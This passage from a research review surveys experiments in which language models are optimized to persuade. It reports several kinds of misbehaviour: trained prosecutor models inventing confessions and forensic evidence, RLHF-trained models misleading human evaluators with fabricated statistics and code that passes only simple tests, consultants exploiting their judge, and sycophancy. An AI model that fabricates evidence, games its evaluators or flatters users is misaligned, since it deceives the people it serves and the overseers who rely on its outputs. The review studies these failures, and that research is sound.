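The researchers repeated steps 2 to 4 once with the improved model, for a total of about 15,000 pairs of speeches. They trained consultants in the same way but without an opponent. An ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with consultants 72 percent of the time even before consultancy training, so the researchers first trained the judge on human verdicts to make it agree with them less often.

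| Effect of training | Debaters | Consultants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge accuracy | Up 4 percentage points | No clear change |
| Number of quoted words | Up 96% | Down 70% (barely significant) |
| Correlation between win rates with the trained judge and with an untrained GPT-4o judge | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The trained debaters beat the version that had only imitated transcripts in 82.5 percent of debates. They became more persuasive while using more evidence from the story, and their improvement carried over to a judge not used in training. The consultants became repetitive, with 98 percent of the quoted material in their second speech repeating quotations from the first. Their success also carried over less well to the other judge, which suggests that they had learned to exploit the judge they trained against.

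After training, the judge sided with consultants about 50 percent of the time, up from 36 percent. If accuracy stayed at the average of 68 percent, the earlier formula puts w_c − w_i at 36 percentage points. The judge's agreement with correct consultants would then have risen from 54 to 68 percent, and its agreement with wrong ones from 18 to 32 percent. Both rates would have risen by about 14 points, but this nearly doubled the success rate of wrong consultants.

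The unchanged accuracy is consistent with the consultants having learned only tricks and no good arguments. In the small scoring model above, a trick that raised consultants' overall success from 36 to 50 percent would change the judge's accuracy by only about 1 point.

The debate result is better evidence than the earlier best-of-n experiments for the idea that an opponent changes what optimization rewards, because the judge read the opponent's actual speeches before each training score was set. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks weaker next to a well-supported one, so debaters gain more from finding evidence.

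Rebuttals seem to have contributed little. To separate the effects of debate, the researchers also tested consultants arguing for both answers. The judge's accuracy was 72 percent when it assessed the two consultants separately and its verdicts were averaged, 75 percent when it read both in one transcript, and 77 percent in debate. The judge was as accurate after one-turn debates, which leave no chance for a rebuttal, as after two-turn debates. An opponent can therefore help just by presenting the other side's evidence. But accuracy with paired consultants did not rise as the consultants trained, so showing the judge both sides afterwards did not make up for training without an opponent.

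These experiments go against a simple version of the strong-optimization claim, since a model can be trained to persuade and become more useful to its judge. But the training was not especially strong. The trained model beat its starting version 82.5 percent of the time, which is a gain of about 270 points by the Elo formula. In the earlier tournament, which used a different judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo gained about 210 points from choosing among 16 drafts. Arnesen and colleagues saw signs that further training would increase accuracy, but warn that stronger debaters might learn arguments too long and complicated for the other side to rebut clearly.

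### Where the benefit of debate shrinks

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three of them, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, as in the reading test. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions with images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the arguments, and equally capable or weaker models judged them.

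Debate gave higher accuracy than consultancy on every task. It also beat having the judge answer alone when an article was hidden from the judge. On the other tasks, it had little or no advantage over the judge alone, even when the judge was weaker than the debaters. Khan and colleagues had also found no benefit on a general knowledge test when GPT-4 debated before a weaker judge, Claude 2. Debate seems to help mainly by bringing out facts the judge lacks, and less by helping the judge reason about facts it already has.

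Best-of-n made little difference to accuracy in these experiments. More capable debaters led to more correct verdicts, but the improvement was smaller than in earlier work. Weak selection therefore does not always help in debate, or perhaps harm in consultancy, as much as the original reading experiment suggests. One difference from that experiment is that Kenton and colleagues paired the correct answer with a random wrong answer instead of the most tempting one.

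They also let consultants choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how a chatbot or a campaign behaves. The judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not. If a developer rewarded such a consultant for persuading the judge, training would reinforce its mistakes as much as its correct answers. When an opponent argued against the model's choice, the judge was slightly less likely to accept a correct answer but much more likely to reject a wrong one.

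Assigning consultants the wrong answer half the time makes consultancy look particularly bad. In the scoring model, a trick worth 1 point raises the judge's agreement with correct consultants by 24 percentage points and with wrong ones by 38. If more than about 61 percent of consultants had the correct answer, the same trick would make the judge right more often. The judge would then be believing true conclusions for bad reasons, and its accuracy alone wouldn't be enough to detect this.

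### Evolving prompts for persuasion or truth

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, optimized the debaters' instructions and left the model unchanged. They began with 35 short prompts in seven families, including rationality ("You use logical deduction to win debates") and deception ("You invent data"). In each generation, debaters using the prompts competed on QuALITY questions. The researchers then dropped the worse half of each family and had a language model write variations on the rest. They ran 20 generations with Qwen 2.5 models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

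In one version of the experiment, prompts were rated higher for winning debates, and in the other, pairs of prompts were rated higher when the judge reached the correct answer. The researchers then calculated the generalization gap, which is the judge's accuracy on the questions used for optimization minus its accuracy on new ones. A large positive gap means that the prompts worked much better on the questions used to optimize them.

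The gap was lower with persuasion than with truth in 10 of the 12 combinations of model size and number of questions. The difference was largest for the smallest model with three questions, where the gap was −2.3 percentage points with persuasion and 11.7 with truth.

A lower gap between performance on familiar and new questions is weak evidence that optimizing for persuasion improves reasoning. Winning a debate never depends on the correct answer, so the persuasion prompts had less opportunity to overfit to the answers. With only three familiar questions and three new ones, the gap also depends heavily on which three are easier. For the largest model, the persuasion prompts did better on the new questions, and their gap of −7.1 points counts as a large advantage over the truth prompts' gap of 2.6. With 100 questions, the persuasion prompts' gap was 0.6 points lower than the truth prompts'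 for the smallest model and 3.2 points lower for the largest, but 1.6 points higher for the middle one.

The two versions differed in their instructions for writing new prompts as well as in their objective, although Reedi and colleagues describe only the objective as changing. One set of instructions was for writing persuasive prompts, and the other was for writing truth-seeking pairs. The more useful result may be that optimizing for persuasion often matched or exceeded optimizing for truth in the judge's accuracy on new questions. At least in debate, it did not necessarily make the judge less accurate.

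One run with the smallest model gives a reason for caution. Rationality prompts did best in the early stages, but deception prompts overtook them in the last two generations. The strong-optimization claim predicts this change, but in a single run it could be chance. The instructions to the debaters and judge also don't mention a quotation checker, so inventing evidence was less risky than in the experiments of Khan and colleagues. In one example, the deception prompts evolved from instructions such as "You lie" to long instructions to claim unmatched expertise and overwhelming expert consensus. Reedi and colleagues conclude that persuasion should not be the only objective, because it can reward deception.

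### From stories to public disputes

Most of these results come from short exchanges about fictional stories, judged by a language model, and the models used were much weaker than today's. The story is a complete and undisputed source, and a program can instantly check any quotation from it. Residents can't check the claims in a campaign letter that way. Khan and colleagues say that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was correct.

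A campaign letter also usually reaches people without a reply beside it, as in consultancy. Selecting letters for persuasiveness may therefore favour misleading ones, even if the same selection would be harmless in a debate. The campaign could add an opponent by showing test readers each draft alongside a letter against the charge, and scoring the draft by what they believe after reading both. A draft that omitted an important drawback would then tend to score worse if the opposing letter mentioned it.

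An opponent's effect is harder to predict when the question is whether the city should adopt the charge at all. Two residents may accept the same figures for traffic, air quality and household costs and still disagree, because one cares more about clean air and the other about the cost of driving to work. An opponent can correct a false figure or supply a missing one, but that won't settle such a disagreement.

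## Reinforcement learning against simulated audiences

Training a model to persuade with RL takes far more audience reactions than selecting among its drafts, because every message the model writes during training needs a score. Researchers have mostly obtained these scores from simulated audiences. Wei and colleagues found that this training made models much more persuasive and multiplied their fabrications. Other researchers report that their models learned to give more information or ask better questions, but these researchers optimized against different audiences and did not count falsehoods.

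### Training a prosecutor

The trials that Wei and colleagues used took place between 1674 and 1913. They trained on 1,121 of them and kept 100 for testing. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters played the prosecutor, and a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror. Each trial went as follows:

1. The prosecutor read the case and the evidence list and wrote an argument of about 500 words. The juror saw a description of the case but not the list.
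2. The juror replied and reported its probability that the defendant was guilty.
3. The prosecutor read the reply and argued again, for three rounds in total.

The reward was

r = μ_3 − μ_0 + 0.1 r_f

where μ_0 is the juror's initial probability of guilt, μ_3 is its probability after the third round, and r_f is a small reward for using the right format. The prompt told the prosecutor to be honest, but nothing in the reward depended on honesty or on whether the defendant was guilty.

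The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and the algorithm compares them with one another. In its standard form, attempt i gets the score

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

and training makes attempts with positive scores more likely. If four attempts at a trial earn 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, their scores are about −1.1, −0.2, −0.2 and 1.6.

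Each juror was either neutral, starting with a probability of guilt of 0.5, or stubborn, starting at 0.1 and prompted to require overwhelming, corroborated evidence.

### More persuasion and more fabrication

Over 100 training steps, the stubborn juror's average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 with the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 with the 8-billion-parameter one. The largest possible shift was 0.9.

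Fabricated claims rose throughout training, from about one per trial to more than six. The number of different misaligned strategies per trial rose by only a little over a quarter. Training therefore seems to have increased the prosecutors' use of familiar tricks more than it taught them new ones.

GRPO may have encouraged this even after the juror was nearly convinced. Because the algorithm divides by the spread of the rewards, attempts with rewards of 0.85, 0.86, 0.86 and 0.88 get the same scores as the four attempts above. Another piece of invented evidence can therefore still be strongly reinforced, even if it raises the juror's belief by only a point or two.

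In one trial, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first round, the stubborn juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and noted that there was no eyewitness and no confession. The trained 4-billion-parameter prosecutor then produced a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a pub, although all of these trials took place in or before 1913. In a forgery trial, the juror already put the probability of guilt at 0.92 when the 8-billion-parameter prosecutor invented a forensic document examiner, bank records and a recorded confession.

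Fabrication was more common with the stubborn juror. By step 100, the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor fabricated something in 73 percent of trials before the neutral juror and in nearly all trials before the stubborn one. This would make sense if invented evidence helps most when honest arguments aren't persuasive enough. However, the neutral juror could move by at most 0.5, so prosecutors facing it also had less to gain from any tactic.

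Fabrication was common even before training. At an average of one fabrication per trial, about 63 percent of trials would contain at least one if fabrications occurred at random. Choosing the best of a dozen arguments could therefore already favour fabrication, if it raises the juror's belief. The result gives little support to the idea that fabrication appears only under strong optimization, at least in small models like these.

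After training, the prosecutors also made substantially more fabricated claims in two roles outside the training tasks: a seller persuading a buyer to view a house, and a nutritionist advising a patient. The 8-billion-parameter model's count more than doubled. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the trials also became more misaligned.

### Which tactics the juror rewarded

Wei and colleagues classify 11 of their 42 strategies as misaligned. Four are distortive: false information, misrepresentation, false promises and rumours. The other seven are coercive: threats, social punishment, discouragement, creating dependency, impersonating an authority, misstating the rules of the decision, and "belief coercion". Training increased the use of false information, misrepresentation and belief coercion the most.

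Belief coercion here means telling the juror what to believe or decide, as in "I urge you to update your belief", which is milder than the term sounds. Real prosecutors do this in every closing speech when they ask for a conviction. The prompt also described the task in terms of prior beliefs and Bayes' rule, which makes statements such as "the probability of guilt is now over 90 percent" more likely. An increase in this language is therefore only weak evidence that optimization leads to coercion in the ordinary sense.

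The list would also miss some changes for the worse, since time pressure and artificial scarcity, like appeals to fear, count as aligned.

To find out which strategies went with larger belief shifts, the researchers analysed 8,800 conversations with the stubborn juror. Some prompts told the model to use only one of the 42 strategies, one prompt described all of them, and one gave no guidance. For each strategy k, they calculated

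r_k = Corr(x̃_k, ỹ)

where y is the juror's final probability of guilt and x_k is 1 if the strategy appears and 0 if it doesn't. The tildes mean that the researchers first subtracted the average effects of the case and of the prompt and model. Otherwise, a strategy could look effective just because prosecutors used it in easy cases.

Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly correlated with larger shifts, but logical appeals and anchoring (setting an early reference point) were also correlated with larger shifts. Because the juror responded to reasoning, RL could have reinforced reasoning as well. Wei and colleagues conclude that training could favour whichever successful strategies were easiest to find.

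The correlations don't show that the tactics caused the shifts. A prosecutor sees the juror's belief after each round, and may be more inclined to write "guilt is now beyond doubt" once the juror is nearly convinced. Belief coercion would then be partly a result of persuasion. But if prosecutors fabricate evidence mainly when the juror resists, the correlation will understate how well fabrication works.

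### Deception or failure to recognize a fabrication

A prosecutor model might fabricate a claim because it fails to recognize that the claim is not on the evidence list. Wei and colleagues call this hallucination, and use "deception" only when the model can recognize that the claim is unsupported but presents it anyway.

They collected fabricated claims that each prosecutor had made at steps 0, 50 and 100, then asked versions of the prosecutor from all three steps whether the claims were true. In one test, the model saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, it saw the conversation up to just before the fabrication and answered a direct question from the judge.

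Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognize, so they had become more blatant. Yet on a fixed set of claims, later versions of the model accepted more as true. All versions made more mistakes during a trial than outside it.

This suggests that some of the fabrication was hallucination and that training made it worse. But every claim in these tests was false, so errors would have risen just as much if the model had only become more inclined to answer "true", without getting worse at telling true claims from false ones.

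A later experiment is more informative because it included true claims. The researchers trained prosecutors to persuade and, at the same time, to tell real evidence from fabrications. The training data contained 481 examples each of real evidence, paraphrased evidence, evidence with one detail altered, and the models' own fabrications. The prosecutors became almost perfect at identifying fabrications, but used about as many misaligned strategies per trial as prosecutors without this training.

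The bad tactics therefore can't be due mainly to a failure to recognize false claims. By the paper's definition, most of these prosecutors' fabrications would be deception, though a model that recognizes a false claim when asked may not check for one while writing.

### What honesty cost

Before RL, a prompt that defined every permitted and forbidden strategy reduced misaligned strategies by 6 percent in the smaller model and 14 percent in the larger one. Fine-tuning the prosecutors on 614 conversations without misaligned strategies, written either by the same model or by GPT-5.4-mini, reduced these strategies by between 16 and 45 percent. But when RL rewarded only belief shift, the prosecutors soon returned to the forbidden strategies. Sometimes the model correctly listed the forbidden strategies in its reasoning, then used them in its argument anyway.

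Penalties had a more lasting effect. The researchers trained for 200 steps, subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy in a conversation. A misaligned strategy was then worth using only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points.

| Training | Change in misaligned strategies | Change in belief shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4B, no penalty | Up more than 25% | Up 76% |
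| 8B, no penalty | Up more than 25% | Up 132% |
| 4B, penalty | Down 57% | Up 27% |
| 8B, penalty | Down 55% | Up 26% |
| 4B, GPT-5.4-mini examples and penalty | Down 72% | Up 31% |
| 8B, GPT-5.4-mini examples and penalty | Down 61% | Up 49% |

Training's relative gain in persuasion was only a fifth to two-fifths as large with the penalty as without it, so misaligned tactics may have produced most of the original gain. The comparison is rough because the penalized prosecutors had a different prompt and some started from a different model.

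The penalty could also make the exploits look more important than they were. It may have discouraged the prosecutors from trying forceful but legitimate arguments, since the auditor could flag even a plain request to convict. The better results with GPT-5.4-mini's examples suggest that the other penalized prosecutors had missed some legitimate arguments that work. But the penalized prosecutors still used some misaligned strategies, so exploits may account for part of their remaining gain.

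Most of the improvement came from a drop in coercive strategies. Distortion was harder to remove, perhaps partly because the penalty counted types of strategy, not individual claims, so a prosecutor who had invented one witness could invent five documents without further penalty. A penalty for each fabricated claim would better test whether honest prosecutors can catch up.

The same Qwen3.5 model served as juror and auditor. If the model tends to overlook a certain kind of distortion, it may believe that distortion as juror and miss it as auditor, and the counts would then leave out the most successful tricks. This is less of a concern for invented evidence, because only the auditor had the evidence list. A similar trade-off between persuasion and misaligned tactics appeared with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the juror.

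### When training seemed to teach information

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You describe a more encouraging change, towards more information and better calibration. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to argue for claims from online debates and similar sources. The listener, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, rated its support for the claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The reward was the increase in that rating.

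The average gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points in three-round conversations, with either PPO or GRPO, but only from −0.01 to 0.03 with a single message.

The reward probably doesn't explain why this change sounds so different from the Old Bailey result, since both experiments rewarded belief change and neither reward depended on the truth. The way tactics were coded explains more. Cheng and You had a language model pick the three main strategies in each message, and found that "evidence", "credibility" and "impact" were the most common for both small and large models. Under that method, even the handwritten confession in the theft trial would count as evidence. A model could therefore have produced both more information and more fabrications, as in the British experiments.

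The audiences also differed. The stubborn juror asked for decisive proof from a prosecutor who had only a fixed list. The Llama listener heard open debates, where a persuader can use any information the model has, so honest arguments were less likely to run out.

Optimization strength may also have mattered. The gain of 0.17 points is about 3 percent of the range from 1 to 7, while training in the Old Bailey experiments added 37 and 49 percent of the full probability range. The comparison is crude because the scales and listeners differ, but measured by score gained, Cheng and You optimized much less. Even after training, their model persuaded the listener far less than DeepSeek-R1 did without that training (1.27 points). The result is compatible with a persuader that starts with better information and turns to exploits later, but it doesn't show that this happens.

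### Learning to ask and to close

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) followed conversational tactics more closely in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to win agreement in situations such as convincing a doctor to adopt a new hospital protocol. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model played the listener and had a hidden profile describing why it resisted.

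An ordinary reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which message helped. The researchers therefore added a process reward, which scores each turn. After every reply, they asked the listener model three yes-or-no questions outside the conversation: whether the persuader had understood its concerns, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether it was now more open to the proposal. The belief state B was the average probability of "yes" minus that of "no", and the reward for turn t was

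r_t = (B_t − B_(t−1)) / 2

These rewards summed to half the total change in B over a conversation, so the persuader couldn't earn more by prolonging it. The final reward depended on the listener's decision and a separate model's rating of the persuader's strategy. The table gives the results for 120 new scenarios.

| Training reward | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | No decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
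| None (untrained model) | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% |
| Decision only | 24.2% | 18.3% | 49.2% |
| Decision and strategy rating | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% |
| Process reward only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% |
| All three | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% |

About 80 percent of the best persuader's first messages contained open questions, and its later messages contained detailed plans and requests for a decision. The untrained model's messages put more emphasis on the listener's freedom to choose and included fewer concrete plans. The first pattern looks like better persuasion, since a good proposal should answer the listener's actual concerns.

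Liu and colleagues say the pattern emerged without explicit instruction about the phases of a conversation. However, every persuader was prompted to diagnose concerns before arguing, and the strategy rating rewarded asking open questions first. RL seems to have made the model follow this advice more effectively, but the experiment doesn't show that rewarding persuasion alone leads to better questions.

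The researchers also didn't check whether the persuaders' plans and evidence were true. In one conversation, a lab manager won over a senior scientist after offering a 30-day procedure with "no forms, no committees". The scientist had no way to check whether the manager could deliver this. Wei and colleagues would classify a promise that can't be kept as misaligned, but under the five categories in this analysis it would be a detailed plan.

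The process reward could itself be overoptimized. At 60 training steps, full acceptance was 22 percent with no process reward, 52.5 percent with a weight of 0.5, and 25 percent with a weight of 1. Over the next 20 steps of the run with a weight of 1, acceptance rose in the training scenarios but fell to 17.5 percent in new ones. That drop, from 30 acceptances to 21, comes from a single run and may be partly due to chance.

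The researchers also labelled 5,108 messages and found a plausible reason for the failure. Practical details, such as who would do what and when, were associated with a 16-point higher chance of acceptance but scored lowest on the process reward. Diagnostic questions scored highest but had no significant relation to acceptance. Putting too much weight on the process reward therefore favoured making the listener feel understood over settling the matter, a gap between proxy and goal that doesn't involve deception.

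### Fine-tuning on the winner of two messages

An approach between best-of-n and full RL is to select good messages and then train the model to imitate them. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) did this for product descriptions, election messages and social media posts. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 readers with different personas, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the message most readers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

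Two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, were trained on 1,024 examples for each task. GPT-4o then checked their messages for harmful content. The table gives results for the version of training that also used readers' comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original model, as judged by simulated readers, minus 50 percentage points.

| Model and task | Gain in win rate (points) | Type of falsehood | Share of messages before | Share after |
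| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased in both models. The paper's headline result, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, comes from the last row of the table and amounts to about 3 more posts in every 100. Some other headline comparisons combine results from different models. The 4.9-point gain in votes came from Llama, while the 22.3 percent rise in disinformation quoted beside it came from Qwen.

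Measured by score gained, this training was weak optimization, even though it changed the models' weights. Choosing the better of two drafts (best-of-2) has a KL divergence of at most 0.19 nats from the original model, yet it can beat a single fresh draft up to two-thirds of the time, almost 17 points above the 50% expected by chance. None of these models gained nearly that much. Falsehoods can therefore become more common even under weak optimization, which counts against a clean division where weak optimization improves quality and strong optimization produces exploits.

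But for most of these tasks, most of the gain probably came from something other than additional falsehoods. For Llama's product descriptions, misrepresentation rose by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if every additional misleading description had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would explain only about 5 percent of the 5.9-point gain. The same calculation gives at most 42 percent for Qwen's social media posts. These limits assume that GPT-4o detected the falsehoods and that the misleading messages the model already wrote did not become more effective.

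Selection may not explain all of the increase in falsehoods. In the version without reader comments, Qwen's misrepresentation in product descriptions rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent, while its win rate improved by less than a tenth of a point. Fine-tuning a model on its own writing could make it less accurate regardless of which messages readers preferred. Comparing these models with ones fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages would separate the two effects.

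### Exploiting a language model or persuading a person

The most serious objection to all these experiments is the scorer gap, since what sways a language model may not sway a person. In the Old Bailey trials, the juror's instructions created such a gap. The researchers told the juror in its prompt that the prosecutor might leave evidence out but that the evidence it did reveal "is always true". If so, a handwritten confession would nearly settle the case. The prosecutor found this false assumption, which needn't mean that the juror was gullible. A human jury wouldn't usually have such a guarantee, and a defence lawyer would ask to see the confession.

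Plain language models can also be too easy to persuade when they simulate listeners. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5's arguments with a "naive" persuader that only repeated that a proposition was true or false. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary simulated listener moved 0.076 further with the naive persuader than with GPT-5. In one extreme case, about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, the listener moved 0.003 with GPT-5 and 0.89 with repetition.

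Which persuader ranked best depended on the listener. The researchers ranked the naive persuader against five leading language models. It came second with the ordinary listener, first with a listener whose prompt described how its beliefs were connected, and last with a simulated listener that stored beliefs in a Bayesian network (a set of linked probabilities) and updated them by a fixed rule. RL against either of the first two listeners could teach a model to assert more and argue less.

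This casts most doubt on the belief coercion in the Old Bailey experiments. "The probability of guilt is now 98 percent" is close to a bare assertion, and a model juror may yield to it more than a person would. Invented documents, by contrast, give a person who can't check them some reason to be swayed. But simply telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive in the British experiments.

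Moore and colleagues assumed that repetition doesn't persuade people and did not test the naive persuader on them. Their ordinary simulator did do well when they compared the simulators' beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar beliefs. Its average error was 0.145, compared with 0.143 for the Bayesian simulator and 0.151 when they used one person to predict another. That test covered only one proposition and used ordinary arguments. A simulator can predict reactions to ordinary arguments and still fail on the unusual messages that RL finds.

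People and models also seem to respond to different features. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of belief change with human outcomes and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight to signs of credibility and overlap with the topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. Moore and colleagues found that appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion in 32 of the human conversations they studied and in 750 debates from an earlier experiment. Training against a model could therefore produce more expert witnesses, such as the invented document examiner in the forgery trial, than would help persuade people. But the human evidence is correlational, and the result for the 32 conversations was only just significant.

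Simulated audiences can be somewhat easier to persuade of the truth than of falsehoods. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o answered 56 percent of difficult multiple-choice questions correctly. Three rounds of misleading persuasion made it abandon about half of its correct answers, while three rounds of persuasion towards the right answer corrected 85 percent of its mistakes. Training against an audience like this would favor true arguments but still often reward false ones. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

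Success with other language models is only partial evidence that a persuader would work on people. Cheng and You found that their persuader also improved with two listeners it had not trained against, and it improved more with one of them, Mistral, than with the training listener. Liu and colleagues' best persuader won full acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna in 75 percent of 60 scenarios, compared with 52 percent from the listener it had trained against. These persuaders had learned more than the quirks of one model, but language models may share weaknesses that people don't have.

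El and Zou tested whether the gain carried over to people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained Llama model and one from the original, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent. The simulated readers had preferred it 55.9 percent of the time, so here the gain carried over almost exactly.

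This is good evidence that optimizing against a simulated audience can make text more persuasive to people. It provides little evidence about whether falsehoods that persuade a simulated audience also persuade people, because the test used the case in which misrepresentation barely increased. A stronger test would present the trained prosecutors' arguments to human jurors and tell only half of the jurors that all the evidence is genuine. If fabrication made the arguments more persuasive only to that half, the rise in invented evidence would be due more to the simulated juror's instructions than to how people respond to evidence.

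## Training on human approval and clicks

Tricks that win over simulated audiences may or may not work on people. Some researchers and companies have instead used people's reactions, such as judgments of answers, thumbs-up ratings and clicks on advertisements.

All of these reactions can occur without a shift in belief. A resident can enjoy a letter about the congestion charge, click through to the campaign's website and still oppose the charge. The evidence therefore applies to the two claims about selection only by analogy. It is most useful for showing how text changes when a developer rewards whatever people respond to.

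### More approval without more correct answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on two tasks with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then paid people to check the results. In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question from QuALITY, the reading test used in the debate experiments, and argued for its choice. In the second, a coding model of the same size wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems. Each problem had an average of 34 tests that a correct program should pass.

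The researchers tried three rewards:

- For reading, a reward model that predicted human verdicts on answers and arguments, collected by Khan and colleagues.
- Also for reading, a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
- For programming, a reward of 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests, and 0 otherwise. This imitated human checkers, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

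After the model was trained, 35 hired readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the trained model or the original. The last column of the table covers only questions that both models got wrong.

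| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, verdicts on the same test | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became hardly any more correct. With the first reward, the readers ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

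These figures also reveal where the extra approval came from. Accepting a wrong output raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while accepting a correct one raises approval and lowers the error rate. If correctness stays the same, then

extra approvals of wrong outputs = (ΔA + ΔE)/2

extra approvals of correct outputs = (ΔA − ΔE)/2

where ΔA is the change in approval and ΔE the change in the error rate, both as shares of all outputs. For programming, approvals of wrong programs rose by about 14 points and approvals of correct ones did not change. With the Chatbot Arena reward, the increases were 8.4 points for wrong answers and 1.0 for correct ones. With the other reading reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points, while approvals of correct answers fell by 4.8. Almost all of the added approval therefore went to outputs that didn't deserve it.

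This result depended on the type of reward, not on RL alone. In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness, which they checked with the answer key or the full set of tests. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or even fell, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less.

The three-minute time limit probably mattered too. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. With more time, they might have caught more errors.

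### Better fabrication or more of it

Both the original and the trained reading models invented evidence, but the original's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained model's were more convincing. In a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with economic statistics that the researchers describe as fabricated, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The original model also sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. The trained model argued more consistently and made subtler errors of reasoning.

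These observations come from reading examples and evaluators' comments. They show that the text changed, but without a count of fabrications they can't show whether training made fabrication more common, as it did for the Old Bailey prosecutors. A model could mislead people more often with the same number of fabrications just by writing more coherently.

It is also unclear how much honest evidence the reading model had. The paper's summary of its training data lists the question and answer options as the model's input, but not the passage. If the model couldn't see the passage, it had to invent any quotation, and training could not have taught it to find better evidence. However, the researchers also describe arguments that quoted selectively from the passage, which suggests the model could see it.

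After training, the model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions (small, separately named pieces of code) and more complicated control flow, so evaluators found them harder to follow. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 percent of the full test set. The original model's program passed 58.3 percent of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

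The less readable code was probably a side effect of training on a reward that ignored readability, not a learned trick for confusing people. The reward depended only on whether a program passed two tests, so a program earned nothing extra for being confusing. The reward did encourage the ability to pass simple tests while failing harder ones.

All of this evidence compares a model before training with the same model afterwards. It includes no measurements at intermediate optimization strengths, and doesn't show what would have happened if the same rewards had been used to pick the best of a dozen answers instead of to train the model.

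### Sycophancy under best-of-n and reinforcement learning

For one kind of behaviour, there is a comparison of best-of-n and RL using the same reward model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied sycophancy, which is when a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user's mistake. They measured three forms of it:

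- Feedback sycophancy: the model judges an argument more favourably when the user claims to like it than when the user claims to dislike it.
- Answer sycophancy: the model's accuracy changes when the user suggests an answer.
- Mimicry sycophancy: the user credits a famous poem to the wrong poet, and the model repeats the mistake without correcting it.

The researchers used the reward model from Claude 2's training, which Anthropic had trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. For best-of-n, they sampled 32 responses to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 and selected the one the reward model scored highest among 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 32. Choosing from more responses reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy. But feedback and mimicry sycophancy increased during Claude 2's RL training.

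Mimicry fell under best-of-n and rose under RL. This appears to match the optimization-strength hypothesis, which predicts that weak selection improves answers and strong training makes them worse. The selection was fairly mild, since best-of-32 has a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats.

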